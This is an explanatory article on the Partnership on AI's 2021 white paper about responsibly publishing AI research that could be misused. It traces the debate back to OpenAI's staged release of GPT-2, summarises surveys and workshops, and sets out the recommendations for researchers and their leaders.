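# The Partnership on AI's 2021 Recommendations for Responsible Publication of AI Research

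## What started the dispute over publishing AI research?

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations on how to publish artificial intelligence research that people could misuse. The Partnership, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, released it as a white paper on May 6, 2021. Two of the recommendations are for individual researchers, two for research team leaders, and two for conferences and journals. The Partnership wrote the white paper as part of a long-running project whose home page is *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*.

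The Partnership on AI began its work on this issue in 2019, in response to a text generator called GPT-2. The research laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February of that year but declined to release the full version, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk. This was unusual in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and the argument over it lasted most of the year.

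### How AI research reaches the public

AI researchers often post a paper as a preprint, before any journal or conference has reviewed it, and then submit it to a conference, where other researchers judge it. Company laboratories also announce results on their blogs. Along with the paper, researchers may release the code, the training data and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make a trained model work.

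An outside specialist can learn from a paper roughly how to rebuild an AI system, if they can pay for the computing. Releasing the code saves them some of the work, and releasing the model's weights saves almost all of it, because anyone who has the weights can run the model immediately and train it a little further on new text to change what it writes. The Partnership calls all of these releases "publication", partly because AI research sometimes skips peer review.

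Openness was the default in AI research well before GPT-2. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, law professor Crootof (2019) traces the norm to early leaders of machine learning, who deliberately established it so that others could check and build on each advance. Crootof adds that closed publication favours large research institutions over small ones. Researchers also have career reasons to publish, since it helps them get jobs, tenure and grants.

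Biologists and computer security researchers had long had procedures for handling findings that could hurt people, but AI researchers had none. The Partnership says AI advanced so fast in the 2010s that researchers had less time to develop them. Of the many ethical guidelines for AI in circulation by October 2019, Crootof could name only three, including OpenAI's charter, that discussed cases where limited publication was preferable.

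### The Partnership on AI

AI researchers from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind and Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft led the founding of the Partnership on AI in late 2016, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Six directors from nonprofit organisations joined the board in 2017. OpenAI, whose decision set off the dispute that the Partnership would later try to settle, was an early member. Data & Society (2017), a research institute that joined in May of that year, listed OpenAI among the existing partners.

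By October 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. The Partnership's *Our Partners* page listed 142 in mid-2026. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists members including Google, Meta, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and UNICEF.

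Companies and foundations fund this work. Under the rules in the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the main corporate funding goes to general running costs rather than specific projects. The rules also require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors on the board, and directors do not decide what a project recommends.

The recommendations are not binding. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* describes the organisation as neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation. The Partnership lists adopting its recommendations as one of several ways for partners to take part, along with attending meetings and joining steering committees. Partners can also volunteer for pilots, which the Partnership on AI's *How We Work* describes as trials of a recommendation in a real setting that end with a report. This was not enough for Access Now, a digital rights organisation that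 had joined in the hope of influencing how companies behave. It resigned in October 2020, complaining of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society".

### GPT-2 and its four releases

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2, trained on 8 million web pages, could continue a short opening with a page or more of coherent prose. It could also do rudimentary translation, summarization and question answering without any training for those tasks. But it made errors such as describing fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

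On February 14, 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, along with a small version of the model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It feared that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Its staff knew that other groups could rebuild GPT-2, but they expected the decision to limit how many did so at first. They also expected it to give the field time to discuss publication, which they thought the field would need to do eventually. They pointed out that people in biotechnology and cybersecurity had been having that discussion for years.

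In May, OpenAI called the plan "staged release". This meant publishing weaker or smaller versions of a system first and stronger ones later, while watching for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, gives the sequence below. Sizes are in parameters, the individual numbers a model learns. OpenAI's first figures were wrong, according to a note in its *gpt-2* code repository, so older articles give sizes of 117 and 345 million.

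| Date | Size of model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million) | Paper and sampling code |
| May 2019 | 355 million (first reported as 345 million) | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a baseline method for detecting machine-written text |
| August 2019 | 774 million (762 million in OpenAI's May announcement) | Report on social impacts, template agreement for sharing models |
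| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Updated report, detection model |

OpenAI gave early access to the larger models to researchers at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, who studied misuse, detection and bias. Some of this access was through a secure interface and some was under a legal agreement. The agreement required partners to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. This is an example of pre-publication review, an assessment of the harm that research could enable and how its authors should release it, made before the research becomes public.

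OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5, the last stage of its staged release, although other developers had already released larger language models. *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that OpenAI wanted to give other developers a complete test case and had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The title of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) suggests how the press remembered the February announcement.

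### How people reacted

OpenAI's announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous to release". The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator* recounts that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, which is ordinary practice, and that a batch of alarming stories then appeared on the same day. According to the article, an accurate headline would have reported that OpenAI had improved a text generator.

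Many machine-learning researchers held OpenAI responsible for the alarm. Zachary Lipton's *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) mocked the "puffy press release" and its animation of dancing text. Others objected more to OpenAI withholding the model than to the publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described the announcement as the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source", and Crootof reports that some commentators suggested the organisation rename itself "ClosedAI". Critics also complained that other researchers would find it harder to repeat and verify results without the model.

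Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, raised probably the hardest objection to answer. She argued in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* that withholding the model hurts students and academics with the fewest resources and does little to stop malicious people from building it themselves. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones and were considering giving vetted researchers access.

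Even OpenAI's defenders granted much of the second half of her point. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman predicted that someone would put an equivalent model online within months. He also conceded that the governments and corporations with most to gain could pay for their own. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle ranges of malicious actors. Withholding the full model made the technology more expensive to obtain, which would exclude students with little money as well as bored trolls but hardly affect a state. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile depended on how many trolls there were and what they would do, and in February 2019 nobody had good evidence on either.

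Not all advocates of release were dismissive. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post from the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued for releasing the model mainly because that side had received little thoughtful input, without claiming to know what OpenAI should have done. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, had already warned, in a remark quoted by Zelikman, that such technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose and drown out everyone else.

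By contrast, people who worked on AI policy reacted mostly positively, according to a look back on the year by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They appreciated an effort to start developing norms for research that could do harm, even if GPT-2 "was not especially risky". In a similar defence, Zelikman called GPT-2 a "good toy example" and wanted the field to develop its expectations on a low-stakes case before a harder one arrived. The two camps were therefore often arguing about different questions. Evidence that GPT-2 was fairly harmless mattered a lot to researchers asking whether to release it, but very little to people who wanted practice for later cases.

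Crootof added that releasing a model is irreversible, whereas a laboratory that withholds one can always release it later. She also recognized that because nobody can predict every misuse, a strict rule of caution would block a great deal of useful work.

She also worried that a company could exaggerate a danger to keep a valuable result to itself. She wanted researchers to be open about what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge their reasons. That openness helps, but less when outsiders cannot run the system. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had chosen its February samples by hand, and people who doubted the danger had no full model to test. The Partnership later listed the same difficulty among its unsolved problems, because a real safety concern and the protection of a trade secret can look alike from outside.

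Some developers followed OpenAI's example within months. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first held back the large versions of GROVER, a model of the same type, and the company Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in an attempt to match GPT-2. He announced that he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers. His copy was weaker than the original, but he wrote in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that releasing it "would undermine my overall message either way". Students at Brown University did publish their replica in August, partly to show that replicating GPT-2 was feasible. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so.

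### The vocabulary of the debate

The Partnership began discussing the question at a dinner it hosted with OpenAI in March 2019. The central term in its white paper is "downstream consequences", which means the effects of research on society once somebody applies it, including second- and third-order effects. The Partnership often calls the negative consequences "risks", including accidents and unsuitable applications as well as deliberate misuse.

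In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring each paper to include a broader impact statement, which discusses the possible social effects of the work. In an ethics review, by contrast, a conference or journal separately examines papers that its reviewers have flagged for ethical problems or possible harm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information will spread and help someone cause harm. A careful list of ways to misuse a model can create this risk, which is a problem for anyone who asks authors to write one. Coordinated disclosure is a practice from computer security in which the person who finds a flaw tells whoever can fix it before making it public. OpenAI used a related phrase, "responsible disclosure", for its approach to GPT-2 in February 2019. The comparison was loose, because software usually has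 an owner who can repair a flaw, but no single party could have fixed people's tendency to believe well-written fakes.

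## How did the Partnership on AI arrive at its recommendations?

The Partnership on AI worked on responsible publication for about two years before releasing its white paper, and its focus shifted in that time. At its first event on the subject, in March 2019, it asked participants to decide whether a company should publish a risky piece of finished research. Much of the 2021 white paper concerns earlier, more routine steps, such as discussing possible harms while a project is still an idea.

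### The dinner with OpenAI

The Partnership and OpenAI hosted a dinner in early March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley described it in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (2019), which the Partnership posted on April 2. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an advance with possible malicious uses. The advance consisted of a research paper, code, training data and a trained model. Some groups considered a breakthrough in generating video, while others considered software that finds security vulnerabilities automatically, or models for conversation and reading comprehension. One of the Partnership's working groups ran the same exercise at its own meeting.

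Four considerations kept coming up. One was risk: how likely and how serious the malicious uses were, what resources they would take, and what people would lose if the company delayed publication. Another was timing, because other laboratories might be close to the same result and a company that kept quiet might delay it by only a few months or years. Several participants doubted that a company could keep quiet even that long, because news of large projects leaks and can push an organisation into publishing before it is ready.

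Participants also asked how a delay in publication would be used. A company gains very little by holding back a result for six months if nobody builds a defence in that time. They therefore wanted a panel to work out how much time defenders needed and whether a few organisations could put the defences in place. Many participants also said that a project is easier to change at the design stage than after it is finished. A team that expects serious harm may do better not to start than to spend the money and then not publish. This point reappears in the white paper's third recommendation, that research leaders review consequences earlier.

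After the dinner, Leibowicz and colleagues reported how 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific, had answered a short survey. Some thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, some thought a review before publication might be useful, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups. But the researchers agreed that if the field restricted openness, it should use the same norms and review criteria everywhere instead of leaving each organisation to design its own.

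This was fairly easy to agree on, since a person could accept it and still oppose every restriction. It also gave the Partnership a reason to continue, because someone has to convene the people who would follow a common standard. On its project page, the Partnership later listed ways uncoordinated caution could backfire. One organisation might delay a release to work on safeguards, only for a competitor to launch a similar system without any. Or a team might withhold its training data as a precaution, and a conference that requires all data to be published might then reject its paper. Crootof, writing in Lawfare that autumn, counted the Partnership's event among the early signs that OpenAI's decision was influencing others.

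### What a larger survey found

The twenty people at or around the GPT-2 dinner could not represent the whole field. A much larger survey, which the Partnership did not run, followed within months. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers between September 16 and October 13, 2019, when OpenAI had released all but the largest version of GPT-2. The survey was emailed to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of it.

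One question was whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review. Zhang and colleagues defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication whenever work has some chance of adverse impact. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change a real decision, such as whether to publish part of the work. They also told respondents to consider how much of researchers' time this would take. Of the 373 people who answered, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed, for a total of 59%, the figure the survey is known for. Another 19% somewhat disagreed, 14% strongly disagreed, and 6% did not know.

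The survey also covered how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Each respondent rated three of the seven on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A score of 3 means the field should encourage sharing, and 4 means researchers need a very strong reason not to share.

| Part of the research | Average score (0 to 5) | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
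| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 172 |
| Results | 4.63 | 174 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 161 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 153 |
| Code | 3.74 | 143 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 173 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 143 |

Support was highest for sharing a high-level description of methods, which 84% said researchers must do every time, and lowest for sharing the trained model, at 22%. Code and training data had the next lowest scores. These three items are roughly what OpenAI had withheld in February. OpenAI had broken with a habit of sharing models, but most researchers did not think models must always be shared. They felt much more strongly about describing methods and results, which OpenAI had done in a paper. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on these questions.

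The 59% is hard to compare with the result of the Partnership's dinner survey, which appeared to find much less support for review. The dinner survey put support for openness and support for review in separate groups, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked about each separately and found that most researchers favoured both. Those views are consistent, because an hour's conversation with the senior author will usually end in a decision to publish. The 59% is therefore better evidence that researchers would discuss harm than that they would withhold work because of it, and a third of them opposed even the discussion.

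Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in academia (80% versus 68%) and had weaker citation records, although Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying degree of bias.

Respondents also rated how far they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, which is relevant to whether researchers would listen to the Partnership. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), the Partnership averaged 1.89, based on 103 ratings. This was higher than any company on the list, including OpenAI at 1.50 and Google at 1.35, but lower than the 2.12 for non-governmental scientific organisations.

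### The Montreal workshops

The Partnership also invited ideas from the public through an online feedback form, which listed possibilities such as a discussion forum, a platform where researchers could review the risks of each other's papers, a taxonomy of harms, and advocacy for regulating AI research publication. None of the Partnership's six final recommendations calls for regulation.

The Partnership on AI held public workshops on May 13 and 20, 2020, with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit research group. The institute drew on them for its submission to the project, *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI*, published that September. Most of the report's six proposals have some counterpart in the white paper.

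| Montreal proposal | Closest match in the white paper |
|---|---|
| Tools for publication decisions, such as benchmarks or outside expert panels | An advisory body and a database of experts, both left as future work |
| Longer page limits, so that authors can report negative results | Flexible page limits, but to make room for discussing consequences |
| A network of peers who assess risks and benefits from different social perspectives | Advice to consult other disciplines and affected communities |
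| Impact statements at all conferences and journals | Impact statements as one of several ways for authors to discuss consequences |
| Publication of a project's expected results, including social effects, before it starts | Early review inside the research team, with no duty to publish |
| Peer review that demands more as the risk rises | A separate review for papers that pose a significant risk |

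A match does not prove that the idea came from Montreal. For example, NeurIPS independently introduced its impact statement requirement that year, and both organisations were responding to it.

The final recommendations left out the most detailed of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's proposals. The institute had suggested that publishers list specific risks and weight each by how dangerous its consequences could be. Each reviewer would score the likelihood of every relevant risk from 0 to 5, multiply each score by the risk's weight, and add up the results. The publisher would average the reviewers' totals. A paper whose average exceeded a set threshold could face immediate rejection, further review by outside experts, or stricter conditions for publication. The institute pointed out that security specialists already rank vulnerabilities in a similar way, and that low-risk papers would pass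 quickly.

Risk scores are only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate them. Security specialists can base theirs on past attacks, but a reviewer in 2020 had little basis for choosing between a 2 and a 4 for the likelihood that someone would misuse a new language model. The Partnership on AI proposed no scores. It acknowledged that judgements of risk are subjective and that the field had no consensus on what counted as risky research, and it left sorting research into risk levels for future work.

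The institute also considered whether stricter norms might drive rejected work underground, creating a "black market" where it would escape criticism. It thought this unlikely, because researchers need reputable publications to advance their careers. That argument is weaker in AI than in most sciences, since AI researchers can post a paper as a preprint the same day a conference rejects it, and readers will find it there.

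It also feared that companies could use "alternative release strategies" as a pretext for suppressing findings that hurt their interests, and that publishers could exaggerate harms to exclude researchers from marginalised groups. To address this, it proposed a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. The list would make discrimination easier to detect, but a list of papers that experts considered too dangerous to publish could itself be an information hazard.

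### The NeurIPS workshop

The last large event before the white paper was an online workshop at NeurIPS on December 12, 2020. Rosie Campbell, who led the Partnership's work on publication, organised it with Carolyn Ashurst of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Deborah Raji of Mozilla, Solon Barocas of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Partnership on AI's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, they spent most of the day on panels because social media, where much of the argument took place, did not always help people disagree productively. They also accepted 15 papers.

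The workshop was part of the NeurIPS (2020) conference, and the call for papers on its website covered many of the same topics as the Partnership's project. It invited work on staged release, the effectiveness of pre-publication review, and how fields such as nuclear energy and synthetic biology had handled ethical oversight. One panel, which included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, discussed responsible publication using language technology as a case study. The programme committee included Zachary Lipton, who had mocked OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement the year before.

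In their abstract for the workshop, Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) described disagreement over the new impact statements. Some people saw them as a crucial first step, while others doubted that AI researchers were well placed to reason about social effects, since this may take different expertise and the involvement of other people.

In its white paper, the Partnership on AI argues that nobody knows a piece of AI research better than the researchers doing it, and that they can step in before anyone else. It also accepts that predicting second- and third-order effects takes knowledge from many other fields. It therefore recommends that individuals change their habits and institutions change their policies, and it wants experts from several disciplines to judge the riskiest papers.

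Participants at the events did not reach a consensus. Some researchers told the Partnership that consequences were not their responsibility and that they should concentrate on scientific progress. Others felt responsible but did not know what, if anything, to do. Many agreed that AI should benefit people but disagreed strongly about how to balance openness against possible harm. The Partnership decided to make recommendations anyway, saying that research was moving too fast for it to wait, and presented them as a first step that it would revise after feedback.

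The Partnership addressed researchers, research leaders and publishers partly because they are closest to research and peer review, and partly because they were well represented among its members and most active in its discussions. It left recommendations for funders to a later version. This is a gap, because funders can set the terms of publication before a project begins. The Partnership's project page describes a team that discovers a serious risk halfway through a project, when its funding already obliges it to publish everything.

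### Lessons from bird flu

The Partnership compared AI with several older fields that deal with dangerous knowledge, including nuclear engineering and the handling of classified information. It devoted separate essays to two cases, one from biology and one from computer security.

The first concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus. In 2012 the journal *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on how the virus could spread between mammals, because the details might help someone start an outbreak. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that people could turn into a threat, recommended redactions but reversed its decision after the researchers submitted a revised manuscript.

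The Partnership on AI thought this left it unclear how much power such a board has, because the board changed its mind and nobody found out whether the scientists and journals would have followed its original advice. A later case was hardly more encouraging. In 2018 a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox, although microbiologists had warned that it could help someone recreate smallpox.

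The Partnership nevertheless encouraged AI researchers to explore a similar body. It noted that the American board was created because of the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001, and it hoped that AI would not need an equivalent disaster first. It also recognised that a national board could not cover a global field, so other countries would need their own. An AI board would also be at a disadvantage because an AI company can put its paper and model on its own website without asking any editor, whereas a biology journal can hold back a paper while experts argue about it.

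### Lessons from Meltdown and Spectre

The second case was a pair of flaws in computer processors, Meltdown and Spectre. Coordinated disclosure is simplest when a single company can repair the flaw, but these two affected hardware from several manufacturers. A speaker quoted by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said Spectre's form of vulnerability was "present in virtually every computer in use". Hardware fixes are also much harder to deploy than software fixes.

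Google's security research team, Project Zero, was among those who discovered the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in June 2017. The public learned of them on January 3, 2018, according to SC Magazine's *Google, Microsoft and Red Hat dish on the Meltdown/Spectre backstory* (2018). The companies therefore had about seven months to prepare, but the process went wrong at both the beginning and the end.

Project Zero told Intel and the other chip makers by email that it had informed nobody else, not even the rest of Google, and that passing on the warning was up to them. The chip makers missed that part of the email. They notified companies such as Microsoft but assumed that Google already knew. TechTarget (2018) reported that a Google incident responder told a conference panel he did not hear of the flaws until mid-July, about 45 days late.

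Developers of the Linux operating system had to publish their fixes as they made them, and outsiders noticed. TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown* recounts that someone posted about the oddity on Twitter, another researcher confirmed it, and the companies had to disclose the flaws sooner than they had planned. A US Senate committee held a hearing on the episode that July, at which Manion (2018), in *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, testified on the lessons for disclosure.

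Meltdown and Spectre are a better comparison for AI than an ordinary software bug. Leibowicz and colleagues said in 2019 that only a small minority of security bugs were as widespread and structural as the arrival of synthetic video. These two belong to that minority, and they show how hard it is to keep a secret among many organisations, even when all of them want to fix the problem and most know whom to contact.

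With AI, it is often unclear whom to warn, as it was with GPT-2. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a new method for making realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight. A researcher could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that work. Checking these claims takes effort, and people who are turned away may complain of gatekeeping. It is also hard to find the right people without revealing that the method exists, and revealing that may itself be dangerous.

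The academic paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) also cautions against assuming that another field's disclosure norms will suit AI, because fields vary too much. The right norms depend largely on how difficult it is to protect against misuse and how many people could reproduce the research on their own.

Coordinated disclosure fits some AI problems better than others. If a researcher finds that a particular chatbot leaks private data, the company that runs it can usually address the problem. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a disclosure process, adapted from computer security, for flaws in machine-learning systems.

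### Who wrote the white paper

Rosie Campbell led the writing, with feedback from her colleague Madhulika Srikumar, and Hudson Hongo edited the text. The Partnership on AI also credits nine outsiders with significant contributions. They include Grace Abuhamad of the software company ServiceNow, Ben Zevenbergen of Google, Liesbeth Venema of the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Sara Jordan of the Future of Privacy Forum, and Aviv Ovadya, who had written on release practices for synthetic media. Another 20 people gave feedback, including employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and Markus Anderljung, a co-lead author of the 2019 survey.

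Eighteen of these 29 people had organised the NeurIPS workshop, spoken at it or served on its programme committee, so the white paper drew heavily on people already interested in the social effects of AI. Neither list includes Lipton or Anima Anandkumar, two of the best-known critics of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement.

People from many member organisations contributed text or suggestions to the white paper, but the Partnership states that it should not be read as representing the views of any specific member. The contributions also do not necessarily reflect the views of the contributors' employers. Brundage, of OpenAI, and the advisers from Google, Facebook and Microsoft could therefore advise on the recommendations without committing their employers to follow any of them.

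## What are researchers and their managers asked to do?

The first four of the Partnership's six recommendations are for people who do or supervise AI research, and none requires them to withhold anything. The Partnership asks individual researchers to disclose more in their papers and make it normal to discuss the consequences of their work. It asks research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify harms.

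The Partnership on AI focused on the downstream consequences of research and on the moment of publication. It mostly left out how research is funded and turned into products. The third recommendation is a partial exception because it covers the stage when a project is still an idea.

### Researchers' responsibility

The recommendations assume that researchers share responsibility for what other people do with their work. Some researchers told the Partnership that they should concentrate on scientific progress, and they have a decent case. A legislature can ban a harmful use and a company can decide not to sell a product, but researchers control neither decision. The Partnership also concedes that society owes many of its advantages to basic research with no obvious application. Researchers might never have started that work if they had felt obliged to show a social benefit.

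The Partnership replies that researchers have moral obligations as members of society, especially in areas where they know more than anyone else. It points out that biosecurity researchers already accept some responsibility for the effects of their work and that many professions have codes of ethics. It also argues that governments and companies pay for AI research because they expect it to have effects.

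The argument from funding is probably the hardest to answer. The Partnership on AI notes on its project page that researchers often describe the good their work could do when they apply for grants. It is awkward to take credit for the uses of research then and later call them someone else's business. Elisa Hurley, who heads PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, makes a similar point in *Taking seriously the downstream risks of research*. Because taxpayers fund much research in the expectation of a public benefit, she thinks academic freedom is compatible with asking scientists to take some responsibility for later uses. This supports a duty to think about consequences and be candid about them. It does not make researchers answerable for every misuse, but the four recommendations do not require that.

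The Partnership separates downstream consequences from two older concerns that people often confuse with them. Research integrity means honest and transparent reporting, so that others can trust and repeat the findings. Research ethics usually means how researchers treat people and data while doing the work. Suppose a team builds a face recognition system. If the team invents its accuracy figures, it violates research integrity. If it collects photographs without consent, it violates research ethics. If a government later uses the system to track dissidents, that is a downstream consequence, which can happen even if the team reported its results honestly and obtained everyone's consent.

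### Disclosing more in papers

The first recommendation is that authors add three kinds of information to their papers, even if no conference requires it and even if they publish outside peer review.

Researchers should first explain their contribution and motivation. The Partnership found that papers often don't make clear whether a result is a small improvement on an existing test or an entirely new technique, or what it would be used for. Research does not need a socially beneficial application to be worthwhile. But if the risks are significant, researchers should name the legitimate uses so that readers can weigh them against the harms, and should point to any known safeguards.

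The Partnership also wants authors to consider downstream consequences in every paper, though it does not expect them to think of everything. It describes the exercise as a muscle that grows stronger with practice. This is a reasonable answer to researchers who feel unqualified, but it also implies that early attempts will be weak.

To keep these discussions from becoming generic, the Partnership suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of original reflection be proportional to the paper's contribution. For example, all work that makes face recognition more accurate carries the risk that someone will use it for surveillance, and readers gain nothing from seeing that repeated in every paper. Authors should therefore cite an earlier paper that covers the shared risks well and concentrate on what people can do with the new work that they could not do before. A minor advance may need only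 a sentence and a citation.

The weakness of this rule is that a small scientific advance can do a lot of harm. A paper that makes an existing method run on an ordinary phone might contain little new science but make the method available to millions of people. The Partnership acknowledges in a footnote that an incremental improvement could push a harmful technology past a tipping point. It would leave most such cases to a separate review by the conference or journal, since authors would add little by listing well-known harms again, but it wants authors to discuss work that makes a technology vastly more scalable. What the work newly allows people to do is therefore a better guide than the size of its scientific contribution when the two conflict, because a paper can be useful to an attacker without being original.

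The last item is the computing power used. Reporting it helps other researchers repeat the work and estimate its environmental impact. It also helps with threat assessment by indicating who could afford to build a similar system. Suppose renting a graphics processor, the type of chip that trains most AI models, costs $2 an hour. A model that took 1,000 processors 60 days to train would use 1.44 million processor-hours, or about $2.9 million of computing, which governments and large companies could afford. A determined individual could copy a model that took four processors five days, since that would use 480 processor-hours and cost $960.

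The estimate leaves out the skill and data an attacker would need, and it goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. It also matters much less once the developer releases the model weights. Even so, it takes little effort to report, and Meta later published one for its language model OPT-175B.

### A worked example

The Partnership mentions face-swapping as research with a legitimate use, digital effects in films, and an obvious harmful one, fake videos of people who never consented. The example below, whose details are all invented, shows what a team might disclose about a new face-swapping method that works from a single photograph.

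| Item | What the authors would write |
|---|---|
| Contribution | Earlier methods need about 500 images of the person whose face goes into the video. This method needs one and gives results of similar quality. |
| Motivation | Film studios could put an actor's face on a stunt double without a long photo session. |
| Known safeguards | An existing detector catches 90% of fakes made with earlier methods but only 60% of these. Researchers who build detectors can request samples. |
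| Downstream consequences | Earlier papers, cited here, discuss fake pornography and political hoaxes. The new risk is to people with few photographs online. Earlier methods mainly threatened celebrities, but with this one a harasser could target a classmate or former partner from a profile picture. |
| Computing power | Training the final model took four graphics processors five days, or 480 processor-hours. |

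A warning that the method "could be misused to make deepfakes" would be accurate but nearly useless, since it applies to every face-swapping paper. From the version in the table, detector developers learn that they need to retrain their software, and social media companies learn to expect complaints from private individuals. The computing costs $960 at $2 an hour, so withholding the trained model would stop casual users but not a skilled person with a modest budget. A team that later improved the picture quality slightly could cite this paper and add a sentence.

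### Making discussion normal

The second recommendation is to talk more about the consequences of research. The Partnership found that some researchers were keen to do this, but that such discussion was not routine at most research institutions. It suggests that researchers hold seminars on the possible effects of their work, get to know colleagues in other disciplines, and ask their peers and managers what could go wrong. It also suggests design fiction, the practice of inventing stories or imaginary products to explore how people might use a technology.

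These are sensible ideas, but individual researchers have limited power to change their employers' habits. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies about how they handle the societal impact of their work. They found that it was influenced by researchers' relationship with product teams, company cultures that reward innovation and speed, misconceptions about what societal impact means, and a lack of support for assessing it. A seminar might clear up the misconceptions, but it will not do much about a culture of speed, which is for managers to change.

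Deng and colleagues also designed an assessment form with the 25 researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing. They tried it for a week with 15 research interns at a large technology company and found both strengths and limitations. The form is more concrete than anything in the second recommendation, and researchers can use it without waiting for their company to change.

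### Reviewing consequences earlier

In its third recommendation, the Partnership asks principal investigators, managers and other research leaders to build discussion of consequences into several stages of a project, beginning when the team is choosing its ideas. This could be a formal approval process or a regular conversation, with more thorough review for high-stakes applications and major advances. The Partnership recommends starting early because a project is easier to change at the design stage, as guests said at the 2019 dinner.

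The Partnership suggests that leaders bring a social scientist onto the team and seek advice from communities the research might affect. They could also split a seminar into two groups, one to think of ways the research could cause harm and the other to think of ways to prevent it. The Partnership would also like leaders to publish how their reviews work. Some companies already had internal reviews in 2021, but they disclosed so little that outsiders often could not tell whether the reviews covered effects on society.

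The Partnership lists several embarrassments to show what can go wrong without such a process. They include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up abusive language from users and went offline within 24 hours in 2016, and an image dataset that MIT withdrew in 2020 because its labels included slurs. An early review would probably have helped with the dataset, since anyone who searched the labels could have found the slurs. It is less clear that a review would have helped with Tay, because reviewers would have had to predict how the public would treat a live product.

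### Why institutional review boards do not fill the gap

Universities already have committees that approve research in advance. In the United States these are institutional review boards (IRBs), meant to protect people who take part in studies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) applies to research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A human subject is a living person with whom the researcher interacts, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. A company that spends its own money to train a face-swapping model on public photographs is probably outside the rules on both counts.

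Even when a board has authority over a project, it is not supposed to review downstream consequences. Under the Justice Department's version of the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". So it could check that volunteers had agreed to appear in the training videos, but not ask what strangers might later do with the software. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on harmful uses of language technology, reports that in practice ethics boards typically review machine-learning projects with human subjects or annotators, but wider effects on society rarely get a review.

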